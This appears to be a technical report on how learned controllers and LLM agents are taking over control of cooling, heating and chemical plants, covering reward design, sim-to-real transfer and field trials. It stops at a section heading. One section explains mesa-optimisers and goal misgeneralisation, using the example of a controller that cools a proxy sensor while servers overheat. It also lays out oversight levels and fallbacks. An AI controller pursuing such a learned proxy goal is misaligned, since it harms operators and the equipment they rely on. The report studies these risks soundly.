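# How Fast Learned Objectives Will Take Control of Physical Infrastructure

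## What it means for a learned objective to control a plant

Industrial control is the automatic adjustment of valves, pumps, heaters and fans to keep a plant near the conditions its operators want. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules for these adjustments, but some rules now come from machine learning. Trained software already chooses settings in some of Google's data centres and at a chemical plant run by the Japanese company ENEOS Materials, and researchers have used neural networks to control the plasma in tokamaks, ring-shaped machines used in fusion research. Controllers that have learned how to act will probably become common in the coming years in cooling and in parts of the chemical industry, where mistakes unfold slowly and a conventional controller is ready to take over. Controllers that have also learned which goals to pursue will follow later, starting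 in offices and other places where little can go wrong. The functions that protect people from fires and explosions will change last.

### The layers of control

A large plant has several layers of controllers, each working at its own pace. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a regulatory layer at the bottom acts within seconds. This layer consists mostly of PID loops. Each loop holds one measured quantity, such as the level in a tank, at a target called the setpoint. It does this by adjusting one valve or heater in response to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Nothing in the loop represents cost, product quality or what the neighboring loops are doing.

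The setpoints come from a supervisory layer, which in many plants is model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the plant to forecast a short way ahead and finds the sequence of moves that scores best on a written objective. It carries out only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Above this layer there may be a slower calculation, called real-time optimisation, which finds the most profitable operating point.

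In refineries and petrochemical works, human operators mostly supervise, and step in as the plant's written procedures require, according to *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026). Their judgement matters most when equipment fails. For *OperAItor* (2026), Vyas and Mercangöz built a simulated acetone plant with eight regulatory loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. When a pump fails in such a plant, the loops keep regulating and the safety functions act only when a limit is reached, but neither starts the standby pump or cuts the feed. With nobody intervening, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Vyas and Mercangöz then gave the operator's job to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. With a check on each proposed action, three of the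 four models they tried reduced the stops to between five and eight.

An interlock shuts down or blocks equipment when some quantity crosses a limit, regardless of what the other layers are doing. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated plant that control researchers have long used as a test case. Its reactor shuts down at a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals or a temperature of 175 °C, according to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026). Unlike a real interlock, which has only sensor readings, the simulated one reads the plant's true state.

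"AI runs the column" can mean several things. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) ran one simulated distillation column four ways: with PID loops and fixed setpoints, with MPC, with an AI agent proposing setpoints to the MPC, and with a gate that checks the agent's proposals. The agent only proposes setpoints and never operates the valves directly. MPC, the ordinary supervisory layer, beat the PID loops by itself in all five scenarios, with an aggregate score of 0.122 against 0.836 (lower is better), so a learned supervisor that beats only fixed setpoints has not shown much.

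### A learned model, a learned controller, a learned objective

Learning can enter the stack in three quite different ways, which press accounts tend to run together.

In the mildest form of learned control, only the model is learned. A network learns from sensor records how temperature and power draw respond to each setting, and an ordinary optimiser searches that model for the settings that score best on a formula engineers wrote. 经济参考报's *深度智控* (2026) is a Chinese economic newspaper's profile of a company that sells such systems. The founder, Li Hui, describes a prediction model trained under physical equations and coupled to optimising control, though the headline promises industry an "AI brain" for autonomous decisions. The company says that 17 days of work in 2021 improved on the AI optimiser already running at an internet firm's data centre by 22 to 28 per cent. The customer chose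 the aim, efficiency, and the system's task was to find settings that served it.

With a learned controller, training produces the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in detail the most fully documented case here, a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two gas engines that make heat and electricity together, a boiler and a storage tank. A controller trained in a simulator chose every three minutes which of these to run and how. Conventional control loops still handled the pumps and valves, and the old rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank left a permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production). Although the controller was learned, engineers had written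 every term of its reward.

A learned objective, in the strict sense, is one that nobody wrote down as a formula. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it, while inferring preferences from observed behaviour is the inverse problem. A plant's learned objective could be a reward inferred in this way from operators' past choices or occupants' complaints. It could also come from a general-purpose AI agent put in charge of the plant.

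The closest thing to a real example is an office in Japan, where a generative AI model chose the temperature setpoints using sensor readings, past data and workers' reports of feeling hot or cold. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) reports energy savings of up to 47.92 per cent and comfort gains of up to 26.36 per cent, which are best-case figures from one office. It also reports that asking the model for reasons grounded in the data let it infer a cost function. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports that the trial lasted about seven and a half weeks over two periods, with people still in the loop. Even so, the balance between comfort and energy seems to have come largely from the model.

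Agents could go further and form the objectives themselves. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to "take care of my plants" and leaves it to decide the management objectives. The paper's experiment was more modest, using a simulated wheat field over 241 days and a written criterion of yield minus resources used. Still, such an agent already has dispositions of its own. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) notes that the most advanced AI systems go through several stages of training, some of which developers intend to shape the values the system acts on. An operator can prompt such an agent to keep the plant running, but how it weighs an hour's lost production against a small risk of damage will depend a good deal on its training.

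### What a reward is, and what its weights do

Most learned controllers come from reinforcement learning (RL), which treats control as a sequence of steps. At each step the controller receives a state *s*, the measurements available to it. In Darmstadt these included storage temperatures, heat demand and energy prices. It then picks an action *a*. The Darmstadt controller chose one of three settings for each of four units, which makes 81 combinations. The plant moves to a new state, and a formula scores the step with a number, the reward *r*. The controller's rule is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return adds up present and future rewards with a discount:

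G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

V(s) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s, actions drawn from π]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With three-minute steps, a day is 480 steps long, so a saving one day away counts for 0.8 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99 and 62 per cent at γ = 0.999. Because electricity prices follow a daily cycle, the choice between those two numbers largely determines whether tonight's cheap power affects the calculation.

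The reward itself usually adds together things that have no common unit. Take an invented chiller that cools a server hall with a limit of 25 °C and can supply water at 7, 10 or 13 °C. Warmer water needs less electricity and leaves the hall hotter. Let the reward for one hour be

r = −(energy cost) − w × (degrees above 25 °C)

where *w* is the price, in dollars, that the engineer puts on one degree of excess for one hour.

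| Water supplied | Energy cost (dollars) | Degrees above limit | Reward at w = 2 | Reward at w = 8 | Reward at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 60 | 0 | −60 | −60† | **−60** |
| 10 °C | 48 | 1 | −50 | **−56** | −68 |
| 13 °C | 40 | 3 | **−46** | −64 | −100 |

Bold marks the action with the highest reward; the dagger marks a runner-up, which overtakes the 10 °C water once *w* passes 12.

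The formula scores the warmest water setting highest when *w* is below 4, the middle setting when *w* is between 4 and 12, and the coldest when *w* is above 12. The chiller and the hall are the same in all three cases. At *w* = 2, a well-trained controller will let the hall run three degrees over its limit all day, because that gets the best score.

Delay can change which choice scores best if the objective discounts later penalties. If *w* is 5 and the extra warmth appears only an hour after the choice, the 10 °C water scores best without discounting, at −53 against −55 for the 13 °C water. Discounting at γ = 0.7 per hour shrinks the later penalty, and the 13 °C water then scores higher than the 10 °C water, at −50.5 against −51.5.

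The Darmstadt engineers faced both difficulties. They counted energy and maintenance at their monetary cost and weighted temperature shortfalls, switching and short running times relative to that, using the old rule-based controller as a benchmark. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three-day runs on the real network, it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller (8.6 cents against 8.3) and fell further short of the required temperature (3.5 degrees against 1.1). It left one gas engine idle throughout, kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, and made no use of price swings. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. The runs were short and began from different states, but they show how far a controller's behaviour can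 depart from what its designers intended, even when every term of the reward is written down.

### Why a good reward can still leave the wrong goal

Engineers can inspect a badly weighted reward, but training on a good reward may also produce a controller that acts on some other aim, which is harder to fix.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimiser because it searches possible networks for one that scores well on the base objective, which here means the written reward. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, searching possible plans as it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and they call the criterion it uses to choose plans its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to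 produce good scores in training. Their example is a maze in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in that maze, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which objective the network had learned. Matching the mesa-objective to the reward is the problem of inner alignment, while matching the reward to what people meant is outer alignment. The chiller with *w* set too low is a failure of outer alignment.

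Present plant controllers probably do not contain any such inner search. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, not its results, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle. A small network that turns a few dozen readings into a setpoint may well be closer to a bottle cap than to an optimiser.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to a system that stays competent in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different goal, despite correct feedback in training. The definition requires neither an inner representation of a goal nor a desire. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran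 past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the error. That is encouraging, although the researchers knew beforehand that they needed to vary the coin's position.

The same kind of coincidence can occur in a plant. Suppose one return-air sensor in the simulator always matches the temperature at the servers. A controller could learn to keep that sensor cool. If staff later rearranged the racks, it would keep holding the sensor at its target while some of the servers overheated. A controller that broke down would be easier to catch, because its erratic output would soon trigger the fallback.

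More varied training helps only up to a point. Engineers commonly randomise the conditions in a simulator. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved why this can fail. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training situations in which the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training accepts the policy. Their remedy is to have an adversary keep selecting the situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In theory this prevents the failure, and in their grid worlds it reduced the failure but did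 not always eliminate it. The method assumes that the simulator can produce situations in which the goal and the proxy conflict, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Neither assumption is safe for an old plant with incomplete drawings.

The order of training also matters. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. The agents chose between unfamiliar pairs of objects consistently enough that a single score per object predicted the favoured one in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. A controller trained first in a simulator and then on real equipment has a similar history, though running a distillation column is a very different task from seeking shapes in a maze.

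None of these experiments involved an industrial plant, and plants have defences that mazes lack. An interlock trips at its limit whatever the controller's objective. But it will not trip if the controller wastes energy or wears out the pumps while staying within every limit.

### Four levels of authority

The cost of a wrong goal depends on what the controller may do.

| Level | What the learned controller may do | What stands behind it |
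|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Recommend a setting | A person who accepts or rejects it |
| 2. Set targets with a fallback | Choose setpoints for the loops below | Permitted ranges, the loops themselves, and a conventional controller that can take over |
| 3. Command equipment within hard limits | Move valves, pumps or power supplies directly | Limits on each command, and the interlocks |
| 4. Perform a safety function | Shut down or block equipment, or fail to | Only whatever other independent protection exists |

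The Darmstadt controller worked at level 2. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents also work mostly at that level, though they reach level 3 when they start a standby pump. They cannot bypass the safety functions.

Official advice favours the lower levels. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with seven partner bodies, advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop and to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control. It adds that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But its list of established and potential uses includes small pre-trained models that run on local controllers and help to maintain a known safe state, which comes close to level 4.

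### Events that would mark the spread

A forecast needs events whose dates an outsider could determine. This report uses five, applied separately to data-centre cooling, large buildings, chemical plants, electricity grids and fusion machines.

1. First year-long routine use: a learned controller at level 2 or above runs part of a working site in closed loop for twelve months, as normal operation and not as an experiment, and is in charge for most of the hours that the equipment runs.
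2. Ten per cent of large sites: one large site in ten worldwide has a learned controller in routine closed-loop use on at least one main process.
3. Half of large sites, on the same terms.
4. First certified safety function: an independent certifier or a regulator accepts a learned component that itself performs the protective action, at level 4.
5. First routine use of a learned objective proper: the same twelve months in closed loop, but with a goal inferred from people or data, or with a general-purpose agent whose own weighing of outcomes selects the actions.

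We define "large" differently for each field. A data centre is large if it has at least 10 megawatts of computing load, a building if it has at least 10,000 square metres of floor space, and a chemical plant if it has continuous production and its own control room. For grids, we count transmission operators. For fusion, we count any machine that runs regular experimental campaigns, and there are so few of these that one machine noticeably changes the percentage.

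A learned model inside an ordinary optimiser does not count towards the first three events, because engineers still write the optimiser's goal and its method of choosing. Suppliers often don't make clear which arrangement they have installed, so any estimate of the shares will be rough.

The fifth event needs the most careful definition. An agent that makes the trade-offs itself qualifies, even if a prompt describes its task, but an LLM that adjusts the settings of an MPC with a written cost function does not. A controller that has picked up the wrong goal from a written reward without anyone noticing also has a learned objective in the strict sense, but nobody could date its start, so only deliberate use counts. On this definition, the starting point in buildings is close to zero. Neubauer and colleagues examined 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026 and found four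 at the pilot stage and none reporting sustained operation. Of the 15 that dealt mainly with control, 12 were tested only in simulation. However, journals lag behind engineering practice, and Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that their review may under-represent the newest agents.

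## How much experience a learned controller needs

Researchers test most learned controllers only in simulation, largely because reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error, and a working plant allows few trials and makes errors expensive. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles between laboratory RL and industrial use, including learning from limited samples. It adds that many real systems have no simulator and that building one can be extremely difficult. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines the challenges mathematically and provides a suite of test tasks built around them. Engineers now have several ways to reduce the experience needed from the plant itself, all of which replace some of it with engineering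 work.

### Four million trials

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, used a detailed simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, to train two policies. One set the water temperature at the cooling towers, and the other managed coolant and valves at the server cabinets. Each policy was a small network with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and took two million training steps.

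Suppose a real plant had to supply those four million steps at the Darmstadt controller's pace of one every 180 seconds:

365 × 24 × 3,600 ÷ 180 = 175,200 decisions a year

4,000,000 ÷ 175,200 ≈ 23 years

If both policies could learn at the same time on the same equipment, the wait would fall to just over 11 years. The result depends heavily on how fast the process runs.

| Time between decisions | Decisions in a year | Time for four million |
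|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 31,536,000 | 46 days |
| 1 minute | 525,600 | 7.6 years |
| 3 minutes | 175,200 | 23 years |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 457 years |

Even these figures overstate how much a controller can learn from a plant. Three minutes after one decision, a large storage tank is in almost the same state as before, so the next decision adds little information. The Darmstadt gas engines had to run for at least three hours once started, which limits each engine to fewer than 3,000 starts a year. A year of operation also includes only 52 weekly demand cycles and one winter.

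Exploration is the other difficulty. An untrained controller has to try bad settings to learn that they are bad, and early in training it tries them often. Overheating a simulated server does no damage, but a bad setting in a real plant could ruin a batch of product or a pump. A careful operator would stop the experiment long before the controller had learned much.

### Practising in a simulator

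Engineers usually build a simulator to give the controller the experience it needs. They model the physics of each pump, tank and heat exchanger, connect the models, add the plant's existing control logic and fit the unknown quantities to recorded data. The controller then practises in the simulator, which can run faster than real time and in many copies at once.

In LC-Opt's simulator, the best learned design kept server temperatures between 20 and 40 °C for 95.6 per cent of the time, against 76.9 per cent for a rule-based controller, and cut the cooling towers' power by 13 per cent. Small design choices changed the results a great deal. A learned controller that set coolant temperature and flow but not the individual valves kept temperatures in range only 64.9 per cent of the time, less than the rule-based controller. When Naug and colleagues trained the best design with a different RL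 algorithm, it reached 84.3 per cent. They also wrote the rule-based controller themselves, adapting a guideline for building controls that was not meant for data centres.

Building such a simulator takes a lot of work. Lademann and colleagues explain that manufacturers often do not disclose their equipment's control logic, and that a model combining slow heating with abrupt switching takes a long time to compute. When the plant gains a component or its electricity tariff changes, engineers may have to revise the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings.

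Even a fitted simulator contains errors. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues) compared an earlier model of the Darmstadt network with the real one over 24 hours. The model understated electricity use by 13.3 per cent and gas use by 11.6 per cent. The simulator used for the later trial came within 6 and 5 per cent of the real figures over two days, but several fitted quantities ended at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the model or the measurements were still wrong. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) notes that errors in building models are often as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control typically saves.

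These errors matter because training looks for whatever scores best in the simulator, and that includes its mistakes. If the model leaves out the energy a pump needs to start, a policy that keeps stopping and starting the pump may look cheap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, while the performance gap is the difference in one policy's results:

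performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the expected performance of policy π. A large reality gap does not necessarily produce a large performance gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that an exact copy of reality is neither practical nor necessary.

Research on buildings offers some support for this. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes agents that learned on building models with deliberately wrong thermal properties and still controlled temperature effectively. A controller can hold a temperature despite such errors because each new measurement lets it correct its last mistake. But finding the cheapest of several ways to hold that temperature depends on small differences in cost, which the simulator has to get right.

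### Varying the simulator

Since engineers cannot know every property of the plant, they often train on many versions of it. This technique, domain randomisation, draws the simulator's parameters ξ afresh from a chosen range and looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from the chosen range

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how researchers training controllers for particle accelerators vary magnet strengths, beam properties and noise in simulation. Two groups moved their policies to real accelerators with little or no further training, which is strong evidence that the method can work on expensive equipment.

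Someone must still choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real plant, and ranges that are too wide make the policy cautious. Take the invented chiller from the previous section, with a penalty of 8 dollars per degree over the limit. Suppose that 10 °C water keeps the well-ventilated half of the simulated halls within their limit, for a reward of −48, but leaves the other half four degrees over, for a reward of −80. The average is −64, so training selects 7 °C water, which has a reward of −60. In a well-ventilated hall, the colder water wastes 12 dollars an hour, unless the controller's readings show which kind of hall it is cooling.

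Randomisation also cannot supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a model with inaccurate parameters from one that lacks a mechanism, and widening the randomisation ranges helps only the first. Varying a pump's efficiency, for example, will never make the simulator produce a sticking valve. Real equipment also drifts as it ages, which makes the simulator less accurate. Engineers can measure the plant again and refit the model, but each round of measurements takes time on a working site.

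### Learning from operating logs

Many plants have years of operating records, and offline RL trains a controller on them without touching the equipment. Its main difficulty is estimating the effects of actions that the operators never took.

Many RL methods estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

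r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every action *a′* available in the next state *s′*, including those never tried there. The network must estimate the values of these untried actions, and taking the maximum tends to select the ones it overestimates most.

Suppose the usual setting is worth −55, and the logs contain enough examples to estimate it accurately. Ten other settings are each truly worth −60, but nobody has tried them, and the network's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest of ten such errors is about +7.7, so the best-looking untried setting appears to be worth about −52. The controller picks it and does worse than the operators did. The same error feeds into the estimates for earlier states. If it recurs at every step with γ = 0.99, it can grow nearly a hundredfold.

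A controller learning on the plant would try the setting and discover the mistake. An offline controller can't do this, so designers subtract a penalty from the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the data. With a penalty of 10, the untried setting drops to about −62 and the controller stays with the one at −55. The same penalty also keeps it away from untried settings that really are better. To choose the size of the penalty, designers have to decide how far to trust estimates for settings nobody has tried on the plant.

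Engineers don't need a simulator for offline RL, but they must clean the logs, align the clocks of different sensors and find out when somebody overrode the automatic system. Logs from a well-run plant also make poor training data, because the plant spends most of its time near the same few settings. Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline RL next, to depend less on their simulator.

### A learned model, corrected on site

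A third source of experience is a model learned from the plant's own data, which the controller then uses to plan. Learning the model takes far less data if engineers fix its form in advance. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of this approach in an occupied house in Indiana. The researchers modelled the house with a handful of physical quantities, such as how much heat the walls hold and how quickly it escapes. They fitted the model to about 700 hourly records, some 6,000 times fewer than LC-Opt's training steps. A house is much simpler than a supercomputer's cooling plant, but the controller needed less data mainly because the researchers had already built the physics into the model.

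The controller first learned to predict the indoor temperature and imitate the existing thermostat. Once installed, it updated itself every day. Mulayim and colleagues report problems at both stages.

The thermostat had mostly stayed at one setting, so the records contained little evidence of what the heating could do. Some versions of the model predicted the next hour's temperature more accurately than the one the team chose, but badly underestimated the effect of the heat pump. If a house is always at 20 °C, a model can predict its temperature by always outputting 20. The team caught the problem by simulating an hour at full heat and checking whether the predicted temperature rise was plausible.

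Learning on site then moved some of the model's quantities in the wrong direction. By the end of the month, the model predicted that sunshine would cool the house. The controller also adjusted the weights in its internal cost function, so it had a small learned objective inside a reward that people had written. The weight on temperature rose quickly on the first day, when the house was getting cold. The weight on the heat pump's electricity fell to zero, and Mulayim and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The controller still saved about a fifth of the heating energy, much like the MPC they tested in the same house, but the occupants complained of discomfort three times. A separate rule kept the controller from choosing a setpoint below 17 °C.

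On-site learning can also fail when a command to networked equipment gets lost but the log records it as carried out, because the controller then learns the wrong effect for that command. An ordinary MPC with a fixed model would lose only that one action. Mulayim and colleagues therefore advise checking that the thermostat changed before using the data. Failures in outside software and measurement systems interrupted their controller five times, and it lost about seven days of operation.

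Training a controller without a simulator remains unusual. Khabbazi and colleagues found that all the RL field trials they reviewed began with training in a simulator. Mulayim and colleagues list one exception, a 2016 trial in a Leuven test room, where the controller learned over 15 days in the room itself.

### How much better the simulated results look

Reviews have measured only indirectly how much experience a learned controller needs. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning for heating and cooling, of which 4 per cent reported trials in real buildings. Some of those trials compared the new controller with measurements of the old one, and others with a simulation of the old one.

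| | Average energy saving, measured baseline | Average energy saving, simulated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 23% | 34% |
| Commercial buildings | 17% | 23% |

The averages give longer tests more weight. Only four home tests and 14 commercial ones in this comparison used a simulated baseline, which is too few for a reliable statistical test. Most of the trials in the review used MPC instead of RL. Khabbazi and colleagues suggest two causes: ordinary model error and researchers' freedom to tune a simulated baseline by hand until the new controller looks good against it.

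A reader could reasonably take a quarter to a third off a saving measured against a simulated baseline. Studies done wholly in simulation need a larger correction, because performance can also drop when the controller moves to real equipment. In Darmstadt, an 18 per cent cost saving in simulation became a small loss on the plant. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a more extreme case on a small, cheap test platform, where an agent trained in simulation fell from 1,061 per cent above human level to 99 per cent below it. That result is little guide to the size of the gap in a refinery, but it shows that an agent with a very high score in simulation can still perform badly on real equipment.

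Data-centre research relies on simulation almost as heavily. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had evidence only from simulation and five had evidence from real infrastructure. One person classified the studies from their abstracts. Companies often don't publish their results, so the true share of working systems is probably higher.

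### Whether the cost per site is falling

If every site needs its own simulator, learned control will spread slowly however well it performs. *Building2Building* (2026) notes that each new building requires its own model and that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. It offers a benchmark for training policies across a large and varied set of buildings before they control a new one.

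*Very Exciting* (2026) takes a similar approach with pretrained models. Its models learned from buildings whose equipment had been deliberately run through a wide range of settings, which avoids the Indiana problem of a thermostat setting that never changes. Without any data from the target buildings, MPC using these models performed 6.4 per cent better than MPC using a simpler model that learned on site, and 36.9 per cent better than a conventional feedback controller. However, all 32 target buildings were simulated, and the optimiser still followed a written objective. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), a research competition, treats whether one pretrained model can transfer across many buildings as an open question.

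General-purpose language models have not yet removed the need for experience either. Naug and colleagues fine-tuned language models on records of their RL policy's decisions, and the best of them outperformed that policy. Models that received only a few examples in a prompt did worse. The fine-tuned models therefore still depended on the millions of simulated steps used to train the original policy.

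AI may save more work by building the simulators. *SimuAgent* (2026) presents an agent that writes and debugs models in Simulink, a widely used engineering program. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) addresses the calibration and acceptance of models that agents produce in Modelica, the language of both the LC-Opt and Darmstadt simulators. Much of this work is programming, which AI does well. Ullah and colleagues also cite automatic calibration that brought models of working data halls to within a degree of the measurements. Deciding whether to accept a model will be harder to automate, because an agent told to minimise prediction error could easily produce the kind that Mulayim and colleagues rejected, which matches the records but represents the heater incorrectly.

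Modelling is probably getting cheaper, but it is only part of the cost of installing a controller. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would take six engineer-days for their RL controller and nine for MPC. In either case, four of those days go on sensors and connections, so eliminating the modelling work would shorten the RL installation by only a third. They estimate that one engineer-day costs more than 1,000 dollars, equivalent to several years of energy savings in a typical home. Reusing their MPC software for summer cooling in the same house took two days, but the model was not accurate enough to repeat the winter savings. Firm evidence on trends is scarce, since only 13 of the 104 papers in Khabbazi and colleagues' review discuss the costs or difficulties of deployment.

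Large sites can afford much more modelling. A data centre whose cooling draws 2 megawatts on average would spend about 1.4 million dollars a year on cooling at 80 dollars per megawatt-hour. Saving 10 per cent of that would pay for 140 engineer-days at 1,000 dollars each. Cheaper modelling will therefore matter most for ordinary buildings and small plants, because large data centres already have reason to pay for their own simulators.

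### What simulation cannot show

Simulation can show that a controller is bad, but it cannot establish how often a good one will fail on the plant. If a controller gets through 10,000 independent simulated days without breaking a limit, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 days, with 95 per cent confidence. That bound applies only to simulated days, which don't include lost commands, mislabelled sensors or technicians closing the wrong valve unless somebody modelled them.

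Simulation is also poor at exposing a wrong goal. *Physical AI* describes an "objective gap", in which the simulator counts a result as a success even though it would fail in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that would not stay in place. More practice against the same score only makes a controller better at earning that score. Simulator tests would also fail to catch the problem with the previous section's controller, which cools a sensor instead of the servers.

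Naug and colleagues plan to move from the simulator to a small physical test rig, and then to "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where the controller receives live readings and logs its decisions without carrying them out. Shadow mode can expose bad readings and strange choices. But because the existing controller still runs the plant, operators can't tell from the log how the equipment would have responded to the learned one. To find out, they have to let the learned controller act. Naug and colleagues would start by giving it supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the site.

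## Measured trials on working cooling and heating systems

Once a learned controller runs real equipment, engineers can meter the energy the plant uses. They can't meter what the plant would have used on the same day under the old controller, so every published saving rests on an estimate:

saving = 1 − (energy used under the new controller ÷ energy the old controller would have used)

The better trials suggest that learned control cuts the energy use of the equipment it runs by roughly a tenth compared with conventional rules. No trial on a working site has yet shown a clear saving over well-tuned model predictive control (MPC).

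### Two chiller plants, on alternate days

Google, DeepMind and the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies tested learned control on two large chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months, and one ran from July to November 2021. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

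Every five minutes the controller chose 12 settings, among them the water temperature at each chiller and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks, retrained daily, predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that had to stay within bounds. The software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules. It discarded any that seemed likely to push a reading out of bounds and normally picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead, to collect better data. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers running, because a chiller could switch on or off only once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

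So the objective, the plant's energy use, was written rather than learned, and the method was close to an ordinary optimiser searching a learned model. It also needed a lot of expert help. The old control program had used the same settings so consistently that networks trained on its records ignored the settings. Luo and colleagues got better results by discarding those records, even though the records were about ten times as plentiful as the data from the new controller. Facility managers had never had to write down all their constraints before, and some of those they supplied conflicted, leaving no permitted action.

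The old program, called the sequence of operations, took over automatically if a reading went too far out of bounds or if the software found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off, but only a person at Trane could switch it on again.

The engineers alternated the learned controller and the old program daily, dropped the first two hours after each changeover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. It kept readings within bounds about as often as the old program did.

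This is a strong design because alternation spreads weather and demand fairly evenly over both controllers. But Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval. Three months of alternation gives each controller about 45 days. If adjusted daily energy use varied by 10 per cent and the days were independent, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 4 percentage points either side of the estimate. If it varied by 20 per cent, the interval would extend about 8 points either side, and the campus result would only just exclude zero.

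The season probably increased the savings. Both trials ran in the months between cool and hot weather, and savings were larger at low temperatures and low loads. On hot days the chillers run near full capacity, which leaves little to optimise, so savings over a whole year in a hot climate could be smaller. On the other hand, the engineers had tuned the old program while preparing the sites, so the learned controller was compared with a better program than most buildings have.

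One of the savings also depended on the accuracy of a sensor. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main-pipe reading to exactly 45 °F. This was a good correction if the main-pipe sensor was accurate, but if that sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm and the resulting drop in energy use would have been counted as an improvement.

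There is still no published evidence of a wider rollout. In a 2026 survey of the field, Rawat still describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, durable deployment. Luo and colleagues had themselves concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work and that large-scale use would be possible only if each site needed much less engineering.

### Fans in a production data centre

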